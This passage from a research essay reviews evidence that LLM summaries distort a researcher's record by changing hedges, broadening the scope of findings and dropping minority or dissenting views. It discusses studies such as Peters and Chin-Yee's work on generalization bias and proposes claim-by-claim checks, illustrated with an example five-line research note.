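Larger models were only sometimes better at preserving certainty. On science news, Claude Opus 4.7 changed the certainty of 56% of the sentences, compared with 75% for the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. But GPT-5.4 changed 46%, slightly more than the much smaller GPT-5.4-nano.

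This is a hard test because imitating a journalist encourages bold wording. By the same measure, published news versions of the same findings differed in certainty from the papers only 24% of the time, but the journalists were not given the same instructions. Most of the models' changes were also slight. When Belem and colleagues counted only clear differences, the rate for the five smaller models in their main experiment fell to between 4% and 16%.

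Those five models also paraphrased 500 academic abstracts and summarized them in one sentence each, which is closer to what happens to a researcher's record. Among the claims that appeared in both texts, the certainty changed in 15–25%, and increases were 3 to 11 times as common as decreases. The researchers have not yet checked the judge for this task against people. The rates of change are lower than the two in five from the clinical summaries, at least partly because they include claims that weren't hedged in the first place. In the experiment with single scientific sentences, four of the five models raised the certainty of 50–75% of the most tentative sentences.

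Models also add hedges. GPT-5.4 made science findings less certain twice as often as it made them more certain. *Loop-Back Authority in LLM Agent Teams* (2026) reports that hedges became more frequent when AI agents revised their own teams' drafts. In the three runs that reached a third draft, the first drafts had 1.2 to 3.1 hedges per 1,000 words and the third drafts had 3.6 to 9.4. This evidence is about revising rather than summarizing, but it is relevant because an emulation that keeps reworking its notes will do both.

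An added hedge can misrepresent a researcher as badly as a missing one. Line 4 of the five-line note is the unhedged statement "I don't believe a probe until it beats one trained on shuffled labels". Summarizing it as "tends to be somewhat cautious about probes" would replace a firm condition with a vague attitude. The check should therefore include the researcher's unhedged statements as well as the hedged ones, and count both added and dropped hedges.

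### Why hedges go missing

Models recognize hedges better than they preserve them. Du and colleagues gave Gemini 2.5 Flash definitions of the five levels and 500 short extracts, one at a time, and it chose the right level for 78%. It was weakest on "possible", which is easy to confuse with the levels next to it. But when it summarized with the plain prompt, it preserved the level of only 46% of the claims it kept. The gap may be larger than it looks, because firm denials, the easiest level to recognize, made up a fifth of the labelling test but a third of the full set.

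Du and colleagues take this to mean that the model can recognize the hedge but favors short, fluent text. The guarded prompt result supports their interpretation, since a few added sentences raised the figure from 46% to 63% without making the model more capable. But labelling a hedge in a short extract, with the definitions at hand, is easier than noticing it in a document of several hundred words.

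Shortening explains some of the loss. Belem and colleagues found that shorter rewrites were more likely to raise certainty, as one would expect if models save words by cutting "may" and "the evidence suggests". But even when the rewrite was within one word of the original's length, several models raised the certainty of about half the science findings. A higher word limit would therefore prevent only some of the loss.

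Models also have trouble choosing the right words for a probability. In *Consistent but Miscalibrated*, Cerda-Mardini, Chandar and Madathil (2026) asked nine models, mostly small ones but also GPT-5.4, to describe simulated predictions with phrases from a fixed list that ran from "exceptionally unlikely" to "virtually certain". The models usually gave the same answer to the same input, but they did not reliably use stronger phrases for higher probabilities. Giving them the exact figures, so they had nothing to work out, did not solve this. A summarizer that turns "maybe 60%" into words may therefore keep the hedge but get its strength wrong.

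A summarizer might also strengthen claims that fit the model's defaults and weaken the others. This would be more worrying for an emulation, because each summary would pull the researcher a little closer to those defaults. Belem and colleagues asked models how far they supported each scientific claim, and found no meaningful correlation between that support and how the models had changed the claim's certainty. They suspect that the changes come from habits learned in training. Science journalism often drops hedges, and in earlier work they cite, human raters marked down answers that expressed uncertainty. Nobody has yet tested whether either of these causes models to drop hedges when rewriting.

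### Asking for hedges to be kept

Asking models to preserve hedges takes little effort and helps. The guarded prompt raised the share of kept claims with the right level by 12 to 19 percentage points in summaries and by 7 to 10 in rewrites for patients. The sentence about hedges may not account for all of that gain, because the prompt also asked the models to preserve the level of detail. That may have made the summaries longer, which would help explain why they also kept more claims.

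Belem and colleagues added their instructions one at a time, which shows the effect of each more clearly. Telling the models to preserve the meaning and not to hallucinate reduced changes in certainty somewhat, but increases still outnumbered decreases. The two became roughly equal only after they added "Preserve the degree of certainty in the original text." With all three instructions, the share of science findings whose certainty changed fell from 51% to 40% for paraphrases and from 64% to 42% for news.

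So even with the instruction, the certainty of about four in ten sentences changed, now in both directions. A profile written this way might have the right amount of caution overall but misstate many of the researcher's beliefs, some too strongly and others too weakly. Counting hedges or averaging certainty scores would not reveal these errors, which is another reason to check each claim. Belem and colleagues suggest automating the check by comparing each rewrite with its source and rejecting those that change the certainty.

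The alternative is to quote the hedge verbatim. Kwon (2026) found in *Manufactured Confidence* that two commercial memory tools for agents rewrote tentative remarks as flat facts, while a simple store that kept the original wording did not. A profile can't quote a researcher's whole record, but it has room to quote the beliefs that matter most, and a hedge like "maybe 60%" adds only two words.

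## Checking whether findings are stated too broadly

Scope needs to be checked separately from hedging, because a summary can keep a claim's hedge and still state the claim too broadly. For example, "Probes may transfer" is cautious, but it is about probes in general, while line 2 of the five-line note is about one probe: "It transferred in 14 of 20 runs, on models under 10 billion parameters."

The main evidence comes from Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization bias in large language model summarization of scientific research*. They looked for three shifts between a scientific text and its summary. A quantity can become a *generic*, which is a claim about a whole category with no quantity attached. A past-tense result can move into the present tense, and a description can turn into a recommendation. Line 2 could change in all three ways:

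| Shift | Line 2 becomes | What a reader would wrongly infer |
|---|---|---|
| Quantity to generic | "Probes transfer between models." | Transfer is normal for probes, on models of any size. |
| Past to present | "The probe transfers in 70% of runs on models under 10 billion parameters." | The next experiment can count on a rate of 70%. |
| Description to recommendation | "Researchers should use this probe on small models." | The writer trusts the probe. |

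The second version is misleading even though 14 of 20 is 70%, because 20 runs are too few to estimate the long-run rate precisely. It could easily be anywhere from about 48% to 85%. The third version contradicts the rest of the note, whose writer doesn't trust the probe yet.

A check for an emulated researcher also has to catch missing conditions, which looking only for these three shifts would miss. "The probe transferred in 14 of 20 runs" would pass because it keeps the quantity, the past tense and the description. But it omits the limit on model size, so a reader might expect the same result from a model a hundred times larger.

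### The 4,900 summaries

Peters and Chin-Yee used 200 abstracts and 100 full medical articles. Half the abstracts came from leading medical journals and half from multidisciplinary ones such as *Nature* and *Science*. Ten models wrote 4,300 summaries of the abstracts, and three of them wrote 600 summaries of the articles. Two researchers labelled every text as generalized if it contained at least one generic, present-tense or action-guiding conclusion, and as restricted otherwise. A third researcher, who did not know which texts came from models, labelled 100 of them. Peters and Chin-Yee report agreement of 0.79 to 0.95, where 1 is perfect.

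They tried three prompts. The simple one just asked for a summary. The systematic one told the model to "take a deep breath and work on this problem step by step", and the accuracy prompt included "do not introduce any inaccuracies when summarizing". The table shows how many summaries of the 100 medical abstracts were generalized, compared with 20% of the abstracts themselves. An empty cell means there was no test.

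| Model | Simple prompt | Systematic prompt | Accuracy prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 2 | 19% | | |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 31% | 39% | 24% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 34% | 37% | 46% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 40% | | |
| ChatGPT-4.5 | 41% | | |
| DeepSeek | 46% | 68% | 87% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 50% | 50% | 56% |
| LLaMA 2 70B | 51% | | |
| ChatGPT-4o | 65% | 75% | 80% |
| LLaMA 3.3 70B | 89% | 76% | 93% |

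The excess over the abstracts' 20% ranges from −1 point for Claude 2 to 73 points for LLaMA 3.3 70B with the accuracy prompt. The Claude models had the lowest rates as a group, and none differed significantly from the abstracts. The lack of a significant difference is less reassuring for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, because its 40% is twice the abstracts' rate and almost the same as the 41% for ChatGPT-4.5, which Peters and Chin-Yee did count as significantly higher.

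Newer models tended to do worse, though not always. With the simple prompt, the rate rose from 51% to 89% between the two LLaMA models and from 19% to 40% across the three Claude models. In the GPT family it rose from GPT-4 Turbo to ChatGPT-4o, then fell with ChatGPT-4.5.

When the six newer models changed the scope of a claim, they nearly always made it broader. With the simple prompt, they turned a restricted abstract into a generalized summary in 14–71% of cases and did the reverse in only 2–5%. Among the four older models, 6.5–26.5% of summaries used generics where the abstract had none, 5–21.5% made new present-tense claims, and only 1.5–3% added recommendations.

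In one example, the source reported that two weekly doses of dulaglutide, a diabetes drug, controlled blood sugar better than a placebo over 26 weeks in young people with type 2 diabetes, whether or not they were taking certain other drugs. LLaMA 3.3 70B described the drug as "an effective and safe treatment option" for young people with the disease. The summary kept the patient group but left out the doses, the placebo comparison and the 26-week period.

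### When a request for accuracy backfires

The accuracy prompt roughly doubled the odds of a generalized summary compared with the simple prompt. DeepSeek's rate rose from 46% to 87%. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was the exception, with its rate falling from 31% to 24%.

Peters and Chin-Yee suggest a possible parallel with people who think of a pink elephant after being told not to, but they have not tested this. Summary length may be a simpler explanation. A single broad claim makes a summary count as generalized, so if the accuracy prompt led to longer summaries, they had more chances to include one.

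By contrast, instructions to preserve hedges did help in the studies by Du and colleagues and by Belem and colleagues. Those instructions named what to keep. A prompt about "inaccuracies" doesn't, and the model may not treat "probes transfer" as inaccurate. A more specific instruction would be worth trying for a researcher's record, such as "keep the number of runs, the models tested and any condition attached to the result". Its effect should be measured, since the accuracy prompt also seemed sensible but didn't help.

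Temperature, which controls how random a model's output is, also affected how often summaries generalized conclusions. Peters and Chin-Yee collected 400 summaries at temperature 0, the least random setting, and describe generalized conclusions as 76% less likely than at 0.7. The figure refers to odds, so a summary with a 50% chance of being generalized at 0.7 would have about a 19% chance at 0. That is still a large improvement from changing one setting, where the software allows it.

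### What an odds ratio of 4.85 means

For the 100 full articles, Peters and Chin-Yee also had summaries by human experts from *NEJM Journal Watch*, which summarizes medical research for clinicians. The experts' summaries were not significantly more general than the articles. The models' summaries were "nearly five times more likely" than the experts' to contain broad generalizations (odds ratio 4.85).

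The 4.85 is a ratio of odds, and odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. Suppose 30% of the experts' summaries generalize. Their odds are 0.30 / 0.70, or about 0.43. Multiplying by 4.85 gives odds of about 2.08 for the models, which means that 2.08 / 3.08, or about 68%, of their summaries would generalize. That is a little over twice the experts' rate, not five times.

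The models' rate implied by the same odds ratio depends on how often human summaries generalized. If only 5% of them did, the models' rate would be about 20%, or four times as high. The odds ratio's 95% confidence interval runs from 3.06 to 7.70, which in the 30% example would put the models between 57% and 77%.

The figure of 4.85 combines models that behaved quite differently. Against the same human summaries, the odds ratio was about 2 for GPT-4 Turbo through its API and about 29 for DeepSeek. The human summaries were also unusually careful, since experts wrote them for other experts. Summaries written by a university press office might have been closer to the models' summaries.

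### Where the habit might come from

Science writing had this problem long before language models. *The association between exaggeration in health related science news and academic press releases* (Sumner, Vivian-Griffiths and colleagues, 2014) compared 462 press releases from leading British universities with the underlying papers and 668 news stories. A third of the releases exaggerated causal claims, according to *Expert quotes and exaggeration in health news*, a later study that reviews this work. News articles were correct 82% of the time when the release was correct, and exaggerated 81% of the time when the release exaggerated. The pattern also held for press releases from leading journals. These figures cover correlations reported as causes, not findings stated too broadly, but they suggest that a distortion introduced in one summary carries over into the next.

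Scientists also overstate scope in their own papers, often using generics to describe small, unrepresentative samples. Models learn from this writing and may overstate scope for that reason. Peters and Chin-Yee also suspect that later training contributes, because the people who rate answers may prefer confident, widely applicable ones.

In a follow-up study, *Generics in science communication*, Peters, Bertazzoli and colleagues (2026) examined how different readers interpret generics. They showed 18 conclusions from psychology and biomedicine to 192 laypeople and 240 people with graduate or professional degrees, and collected 50 responses each from ChatGPT-5 and DeepSeek-V3.1. Each conclusion came in three versions: a generic ("statins reduce..."), a past-tense version, and a hedged one with "might" or "the study suggests". Readers rated from 1 to 5 how widely each conclusion applied and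 how credible it was.

On average, people and models together rated the past-tense versions 0.36 points narrower than the generics. Psychologists rated the conclusions 0.32 points narrower than laypeople did, and biomedical researchers rated them 0.49 points narrower. ChatGPT-5 rated them 0.25 points broader than laypeople did, and DeepSeek rated them 0.53 points broader. The two models also rated the conclusions more credible than laypeople did, by 1.05 and 0.69 points respectively.

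Peters and colleagues suggest that models may overuse generics because they overrate how credible generics are. The study's ratings support this only partly. Models rated all three versions as more credible than laypeople did, by similar margins, which doesn't explain why a model would replace one version with another. The scope ratings may explain it better, because the gap between models and laypeople was wider for past-tense claims than for generics. Models therefore seem to treat the past tense as less of a limit than laypeople do. If a summarizer treats "transferred" and "transfers" as nearly equivalent, it may not keep the original tense.

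The readers also chose the best wording for a finding. Of the people who made a choice, 64% picked "this study suggests" and 6% picked the bare generic. ChatGPT-5 picked the generic in 52% of its responses and DeepSeek in only 4%, although an earlier DeepSeek model had been one of the strongest generalizers in the 2025 study. The wording a model picks when asked may therefore be a poor guide to how it summarizes.

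A summarizer may also state a finding too broadly because the broad version fits what the model already believes. In *Why Do LLMs Accept Generics?* (Abassy, Feng and colleagues, 2026), twelve models rated everyday generic statements such as "Ducks lay eggs". Their ratings depended partly on how common the property was, as people's do, but most on whether the model judged the statement to be true. A summarizer that worked the same way might accept "probes transfer" even if the note limits the finding to 14 of 20 runs. This is only a guess, because the study tested ratings rather than summaries. If it is right, it would be bad for an emulation, because the researcher's findings would drift towards the model's defaults.

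### Is a broader summary a worse one?

Broad wording is sometimes justified. Peters and Chin-Yee judged only whether the broader claims went beyond the source, not whether they were true. In *AI Overgeneralizes Science*, Grawitch objects that this makes ordinary inference look like error. He argues that abstracts are deliberately cautious, that scientists generalize much more freely in their discussion sections, and that readers expect some of this interpretation in a summary.

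Thelwall (2026), in *Will AI be overconfident about academic research findings when reliant on abstracts?*, had a language model rate how strongly different sections of each paper stated its main claim. Outside the social sciences and humanities, claims tended to be stronger in the abstract than in the discussion. Comparing summaries with abstracts could therefore make models look better than they are. This difference is also a reason not to build a profile from abstracts alone, which is what *DeepConnect* does.

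Grawitch's point about inference is fair for a reader who wants to know what a study means, but it is weaker for an emulated researcher, because the summary is supposed to record what that person concluded. If the researcher saw 14 successes in 20 runs and declined to claim that probes transfer, a profile that includes that claim misrepresents them, even if the claim is true.

In *The 42 problem in AI-assisted research*, Spitale and Germani (2026) defend short summaries on different grounds, arguing that the alternative is often to read nothing. Someone deciding whether a paper deserves a closer look may only need the direction of its result. The summary becomes a problem when it is later used for a purpose where the missing conditions matter. Spitale and Germani call this a prediction, since nobody has followed a machine-written summary from one use to the next. Compaction makes it quite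 likely, though, because the summarizer has to write before anyone knows the next question.

Tense is also an imperfect sign of scope. One source in the 2025 study reported that bariatric surgery "was associated" with fewer obesity-related cancers among adults with obesity. DeepSeek wrote that this source concluded surgery "is associated" with fewer. This counts as an overgeneralization, although the summary still credits the source and specifies the patient group. The change in tense would mislead few readers, so the percentages include some trivial cases.

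Putting everything in the past tense, as Peters and Chin-Yee recommend for results, would help little when the reader is a model that is largely insensitive to tense, and it could do harm. Line 4 of the note, "I don't believe a probe until it beats one trained on shuffled labels", is in the present tense because it is a standing rule. Changing it to "The researcher did not believe the probe" would describe a single event and give the emulation no basis for applying the rule to the next probe.

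### Models from 2026

Peters and Chin-Yee finished testing in March 2025, and every model in their study is now old. Nobody seems to have published a repeat of the study on 2026 models, and Spitale and Germani were still citing its figures in October 2026. Grawitch tried the three prompts on ChatGPT 5.2 Instant and Claude Sonnet 4.5 and did not reliably see the same shifts, but he used only one article and calls the test anecdotal. Current models may be much better or no better, so we can't infer today's rate from the 2025 percentages.

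The closest recent evidence is about a related task. Zyskind (2026), in *Language Models Make New Research Sound Old*, asked six systems, including GPT-6 Astra, whether someone had already studied a research question. In one test, the questions came from newly accepted papers that the models could not have seen. The systems claimed 43 times that an earlier paper had nearly answered the question, and 34 of these claims were wrong because the paper differed from the question in several important ways. Leading models in 2026 therefore still overstated how much a study covers, at least when relating it to a new question.

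The same systems caught most of these mistakes when they checked each paper separately, rejecting 31 of the 34 wrong claims. Zyskind made a larger set of questions by altering ones that published papers had answered. On this set, three of the systems rejected 120 of 138 wrong claims and only 15 of 245 correct ones. This resembles the evidence on hedges, where a model could usually recognize the right level of certainty but often failed to preserve it.

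### Running the check

The best available approach is to check each finding separately. For every finding in the source, the checker lists the quantity, the systems or people the finding applies to, any other conditions, and whether the researcher recommended anything. A judge then compares the finding with its version in the summary and decides whether the summary applies it more widely. Asking only whether the source supports the summary isn't enough. *Quantifying Claim Smoothing by LLM Research Agents* (2026) points out that a claim can gloss over what it omits even when every document cited for it supports it.

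The judge also needs to tell a widened claim from an invented one, and could use the rule in *Verifiable by Construction* (2026), a study of clinical claims and the quotations behind them. A claim counts as "scope inflation" only if the quotation states a narrower scope and the claim loosens or drops it. If the quotation doesn't address the point, the claim is an unsupported addition. By this rule, "the probe transferred on models of every size" inflates line 2, while "the probe also transferred between languages" adds to it. The distinction helps with repairs because restoring the missing condition fixes the first claim, while the second must be deleted.

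A quick scan for suspicious wording can catch obvious cases before these checks begin. *meta-pipe* (2026), an automated system for writing medical reviews, searches its drafts for twelve patterns, such as "all patients with cancer should" when the study covered one type of cancer, or "long-term" benefits after twelve months of follow-up. For a researcher's record, the list could include "probes are" and "models can". The scan will also flag broad claims that the researcher really made, so each match should be checked against the source before it is corrected.

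The judge should also look for findings stated too narrowly. Of 200 abstracts, Claude 2 made 6.5% narrower and 5% broader. A researcher who writes "benchmarks reward memorization" may mean exactly that, and a summary that says "some benchmarks in this study rewarded memorization" would replace the researcher's conviction with an observation.

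## Checking whether minority and dissenting views survive

A researcher's record often includes other people's opinions, as in line 3 of the five-line note: "The rest of the group calls this settled; I don't, because the control shared training data." Summaries of many opinions tend to favour the common ones. A view repeated in 90 comments looks important, because in most writing the repeated point is the main one. Summarizers also save words by merging similar statements, and they fold the unusual ones in with the rest. If three colleagues want "more controls" and a fourth says that the control shared training data, "several colleagues asked for better controls" covers all four but loses the only specific objection.

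### Proportion and coverage

Suppose 100 people comment on a proposal that a lab publish the code for its probes. Ninety are in favour, because others could then check the lab's results. Six are against because the code would help people train models that evade the probes, and four are against because helping outside users would take time from research. A summary can represent these comments in proportion to their numbers, or it can cover each distinct view. Here are three summaries:

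- **A** has ten sentences. Nine repeat that others could check the results, and one mentions evasion.
- **B** has three sentences: "Most are in favour, because others could check the results. Some fear that it would help people evade the probes. A few say that helping outside users would take too much time."
- **C** has two sentences: "Most are in favour. Some are against."

| Summary | Sentences in favour | In proportion to numbers? | Views covered, with their reasons |
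|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9 of 10 | yes | 2 of 3 |
| B | 1 of 3 | no | 3 of 3 |
| C | 1 of 2 | no | 0 of 3 |

The verdicts on proportion follow a rule from Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Fair Abstractive Summarization of Diverse Perspectives*. They call a summary unfair if any group's share of it is less than 80% of that group's share of the source. They estimate the shares from similarities in wording and meaning. Counting sentences is a rough substitute. B fails because it is unfair to the majority. Supporters wrote 90% of the comments but get a third of the sentences.

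Many summaries fail the proportion test. GPT-4's summaries of Amazon reviews were unfair 74% of the time. The test was strict, though, because a summary of eight reviews had to represent every star rating in proportion. Human-written summaries often failed too. When Zhang and colleagues added a definition of fairness to the prompt, GPT-3.5's rate of unfair summaries fell only from 51% to 47%.

In December 2024, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Coverage-based Fairness in Multi-document Summarization*, objected that proportion rewards repetition. A summary can convey numbers with words like "most" and "a few", so it doesn't need nine sentences for the majority. Their alternative, Equal Coverage, uses the chance that a randomly chosen comment supports a randomly chosen sentence of the summary. This chance should be the same for every group:

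Equal Coverage score = average, over the groups, of |coverage of the group − coverage of all comments|

A score of 0 is perfectly fair. The method first removes sentences that repeat each other, which leaves A with two. Every supporter backs one of the two, so the supporters' coverage is 0.5. Only six of the ten opponents back one, so theirs is 0.3. Coverage for all 100 comments is 0.48, and A's score is the two groups' average gap from that figure, (0.02 + 0.18) / 2 = 0.10. In B, every comment supports exactly one of the three sentences, so both groups have the same coverage and the score is 0.

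But C also scores 0, although it gives no reasons. Treating each reason for opposing as a separate group would not help, since all ten opponents support the sentence "Some are against." Like a faithfulness check, Equal Coverage starts from the summary's sentences, so it can't detect missing reasons.

Equal Coverage still matches what people mean by fair better than proportion does. Li and colleagues showed people 25 summaries of product reviews for which the two measures gave different results, and people agreed with Equal Coverage on 17.

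A single summary can favour one group by chance. Li and colleagues therefore added Coverage Parity, which averages each group's excess or shortfall in coverage over many summaries so that only systematic differences remain. Nearly all of the 13 models they tested on reviews, tweets and news systematically favoured some group. The favoured group depended on the material. For example, the models over-represented tweets that supported their target, but news articles that opposed it.

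When summarizing product reviews, most models favoured negative reviews overall, and they also tended to favour whichever side was larger. Of six models with separate figures, all over-represented negative reviews when most reviews were negative, and five over-represented positive reviews when most were positive. Positive reviews generally lost more representation when outnumbered than negative ones did. A critical minority may therefore survive better than an approving one, but this evidence covers only product reviews.

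### Summaries of 1,000 opinions

*Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025) tested how well models summarize public debate. The researchers collected opinions from 300 people in the United States on each of ten questions, about subjects such as tipping and health insurance. Five models wrote 750 summaries of these opinions. Another 4,500 people each wrote their own opinion and rated how well a summary represented it. They also rated how informative and neutral the summary was, and whether policymakers should use it. The researchers then trained a small model to predict these ratings and used it to score summaries by 18 models on a scale from 0 to 1.

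The average score across the four qualities ranged from 0.55 for the smallest model to 0.62 for GPT-5-Mini. Scores rose as the number of opinions in the input grew from 10 to about 100, then levelled off.

To study minority opinions, the researchers collected 1,000 new answers on whether US tariff policy would have a positive or negative impact and 1,000 on how AI had changed the person's life. They identified minority opinions in two ways, by asking people whether their opinion differed from that of most Americans and by using software to pick out the most unusual answers. The table shows how much lower minority opinions scored on representativeness than the rest.

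| Minority | Tariffs | AI in people's lives |
|---|---|---|
| People who said their opinion differed from most | up to 0.08 | about 0.02 |
| Unusual answers picked by software | 0.03 | 0.04 |
| Random answers, for comparison | 0.001–0.002 | 0.001–0.002 |

The people who felt they were in the minority hardly overlapped with those the software identified as a minority. The first group often gave ordinary but tentative answers, such as being unsure about tariffs until there was more data. The software compared each answer only with others on the same side or the same theme, so it found people with unusual reasons for a common position. One wrote that tariffs help restart conversations about race. A researcher may likewise agree with the field for unusual reasons, which a summary could omit while still reporting the conclusion correctly.

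With 300 opinions on each of the ten original questions, unusual answers scored 0.036 lower on average, with a range of 0.031 to 0.040 across models. The loss is consistent but small. For comparison, the best and worst of the 18 models differed by 0.05 to 0.1 on representativeness.

The scoring model also limits how much we can conclude from these gaps. Its scores correlated with people's ratings at only about 0.48, although that was better than any general-purpose model in the comparison. It may also give low scores to unusual opinions only because it saw few of them in training, and the random comparison can't rule this out. An average also doesn't show whether the summaries blurred every minority opinion slightly or dropped a few completely.

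### Deciding what to keep before writing

One possible remedy is to settle which opinions go into the summary before a model writes any prose. Aghaebe, Apekey and colleagues (2026), in *Faithful Summarisation under Disagreement via Belief-Level Aggregation*, did this with film reviews:

1. A model reads each review and records whether the critic was positive or negative about seven aspects, such as plot, script and pacing.
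2. A program considers all 128 possible combinations of seven verdicts. It adds up how far each combination disagrees with the individual critics, and picks the one with the least disagreement.
3. A model turns each of the seven verdicts into a sentence.
4. A model combines the sentences into a paragraph.

The test used 914 films with about 94 short reviews each. GPT-4.1 graded the summaries from 0 to 10 on how completely they covered the critics' opinions.

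| Method | Coverage grade, lowest to highest model | Coverage grade, GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| Combine opinions by rule, then write | 6.88–7.21 | 6.88 |
| Give the model all the reviews and ask for a synthesis | 1.45–7.17 | 7.03 |
| Have the model answer questions about the reviews first | 4.30–5.30 | not tested |

The weak models got much higher scores with the rule. The smallest one went from 1.45 to 6.89, partly because it stopped producing bits of program code instead of a summary. GPT-5's coverage did not improve, and its grade for expressing disagreement between critics fell from 6.66 to 5.13.

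The rule itself may explain that fall, because adding up disagreements this way amounts to a majority vote on each aspect, though Aghaebe and colleagues present it as an alternative to majority voting. If 90 critics like the plot and 10 don't, "good plot" conflicts with 10 critics and "bad plot" with 90, so the program picks "good plot" and drops the minority view. The rule still preserves contrasts between aspects, such as strong acting and a weak script. For the 100 comments about probe code, it would return "in favour" and no objections. The first step would already have dropped the reasons, because it records only whether each opinion is positive or negative.

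A different rule could avoid both problems, for example by keeping every distinct position along with who holds it, why, and how many people share it. The advantage of the approach is that someone can inspect the list and the rule before the model writes anything.

Asking the model to count opinions before it writes takes less work. In *REFER*, Huang, Fayek and Zhang (2025) told five models to work out how many texts were on each side and then write a balanced summary that reflected those numbers. They tried this on 900 sets of product reviews and 900 sets of political tweets, and measured how many summaries failed a test of proportion.

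The gains were small. For reviews, when the prompt also asked for step-by-step thinking, the instruction to count lowered GPT-4o-mini's rate of unfair summaries from 55.2% to 51.4%, and GPT-4o's from 54.9% to 52.7%. Without that request, the instruction to count raised the rate for Llama 3 8B, a small model, from 57.2% to 62.2%. In one example where the prompt did ask for step-by-step thinking, Llama 3 8B did not follow the instruction to count.

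For political tweets, the unfairness rate stayed close to two-thirds whatever the prompt. That is suspicious because two-thirds of the sets were split three to one and the rest were split evenly, so the same rate would result if every uneven set failed and every even set passed. This would happen if the summaries, or the software that measured them, gave both sides about equal weight regardless of the input. The majority would then get less than its share, so a high unfairness rate doesn't necessarily mean that minority views were missing.

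We can't tell from these numbers whether counting or combining by rule works better. Huang and colleagues measured proportion and Aghaebe and colleagues measured coverage, on different texts, and neither team tested the other's method. But both sets of results favour doing the counting outside the model. Huang and colleagues got their fairest summaries from a prompt that gave the model the true counts.

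### Two ways for one person to be a minority

These studies are about crowds, and they apply directly to an emulated researcher only where the record includes group discussions, such as meeting transcripts. Extending them to one person's own writing is an inference. A researcher's view can be a minority view in two senses:

- **Against the field.** The researcher disagrees with what most people in the field have written, and so with most of what the model learned from.
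- **Within the record.** The researcher holds a conviction firmly but rarely states it.

A researcher's notes may give prominence to a view that dissents from their field, but the opposite view is far more common in the model's training data. *DOCKET* (Spangher, Peale and colleagues, 2026) suggests how unevenly models can favor different groups' views. It compared models' feedback on proposed US regulations with real comments from the public. Only 18–30% of the models' feedback matched anything people had said. Most models agreed most with government commenters, in one case on 68% of their claims, and least with labor unions, in one case on 26%. Asking the models to adopt a persona did not remove the skew, which matters for any simulated person. But the models were writing their own comments, so the study can't show that they would drop a union's view when summarizing it.

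A researcher's convictions can be rare in their notes because people write most about whatever they are working on. They may state their firmest rules only once because the rules seem obvious to them. In a hundred notes on probes, results might appear ninety times and a rule about shuffled labels once. A summarizer that treats repetition as a sign of importance would keep the results and drop the rule. Nobody seems to have tested whether models do this with one person's record.

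Repetition sometimes shows what matters to a person. A researcher who stated a view only once, eight years ago, may have since given it up, or may have thought it too obvious to repeat. Counting mentions can't distinguish these cases, so it is worth asking the researcher about strong statements that appear only once or twice.

### Tests with a single author

In early 2026, Xia, Batorski and colleagues tested whether summaries keep the stance of a single text. For *AI-Powered Browsers Are Broadly Accurate News Summarizers That Reduce Political Bias*, they used the AI features built into three web browsers to summarize 13,777 political news articles. About 31% of the articles with a left or right slant got a more neutral summary, while only 2.6% of neutral articles got a slanted one. Summaries of articles that foregrounded the writer's opinions or personal stories lost some of that personal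 tone 73% of the time.

A language model labelled the slant, and its labels matched human labels only 80% of the time, so some of the apparent shift is probably labelling error. Microsoft Edge toned down 53% of right-leaning articles and 34% of left-leaning ones, while the other two browsers treated the two sides about equally.

Xia and colleagues see benefits in this for news readers, but warn that the summaries reflect less of what the journalist intended. In a researcher's profile, neutrality would simply be a loss. If line 3 were neutralized to "There are differing views on whether the result is settled", the emulation could no longer tell from it which view is its own.

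Human summarizers do this too. According to *P^3SUM* (2023), more than half of the human reference summaries in two standard news collections changed the article's political stance. Developers have used these collections to train and test summarizers, so models may have learned some of this flattening from people.

A summary can also keep a person's position and lose the argument for it. In *ARC*, Elaraby and Litman (2025) tested this on 1,049 legal opinions and 40 computer-graphics papers. They split each important argument in the legal opinions into the issue, the reasons and the conclusion, then checked which parts appeared in summaries by eight models. On a subset of 100 opinions, the models covered conclusions better than reasons or issues. The gap narrowed but remained when they compared only arguments of similar length.

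The models missed 28–56% of the facts in the important arguments and got at most 6% wrong. They covered the papers better overall, and the best model came close to the human summaries. In the papers, the models were weakest on background claims (statements about earlier research or accepted knowledge). All eight models were small (at most 14 billion parameters), so current leading models may do better.

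A summarizer could drop parts of line 3 in the same way, since the group's view is a background claim and the writer's dissent is a conclusion with a reason.

| Summary of line 3 | Group's view | Dissent | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| "The researcher has doubts about the result." | absent | kept, but vague | absent |
| "Unlike the group, the researcher does not consider the result settled." | kept | kept | absent |
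| "The group calls the result settled. The researcher disagrees, because the control shared training data." | kept | kept | kept |

The second version would pass most checks for dissent, and an emulation that had only this version would disagree with the same people about the same result as the real researcher. But suppose someone reruns the experiment with a control that shares no training data. The real researcher would probably withdraw the objection, or at least look for a new one. The emulation couldn't tell that the new control resolves its objection. It might keep objecting to stay consistent with its profile, or give in to the first colleague who pushes back, and either way the model would be making up the reason.

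A check for dissent should therefore test separately whether the summary keeps the opposing view, the disagreement and the reason. It should also confirm that the summary credits each view to the right person, because a summary that says "the control shared training data, but the matter is settled" contains most of line 3 but reverses the writer's position.

Asking the model to list the arguments before it summarizes may help it keep the reasons. *Improving Argument Saliency Coverage in Small LLMs for Long Legal Opinion Summarization* (2026) includes a prompt that makes the model first write out each issue, its reasoning and its conclusion. On a scale from 0 to 1, this raised coverage of the important arguments from 0.41 to 0.58 for a model with 0.6 billion parameters, but only from 0.66 to 0.70 for one with 8 billion. Training the 8-billion-parameter model on 1,000 summaries by a bigger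 model worked better, raising coverage to 0.78.

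## Checking whether position in the text decides what is kept

A summarizer can also drop a dissent because of its position in the text. It might keep a sentence at the top of a short record but omit the same sentence from the middle of a long one. If a check labels items only by kind, the omission would seem to have happened because the sentence was a dissent.

Position in the source can affect a summary in three ways. The model may favour the opening, skip the middle while keeping material from both ends, or cover the middle but misstate it more often than the rest. The first two are failures of coverage and leave an emulated researcher knowing less, while the third is a failure of faithfulness and leaves it believing something the researcher never said.

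Low coverage is easy to mistake for low faithfulness. Wan, Vig and colleagues (2024), in *On Positional Bias of Faithfulness for Long-form Summarization*, imagine a summary of five documents with one accurate sentence about each. Each document supports only one of the five sentences, so the summary seems 20% faithful when checked against any single document. They therefore score each sentence against the document that supports it best.

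### Why the ends get more attention

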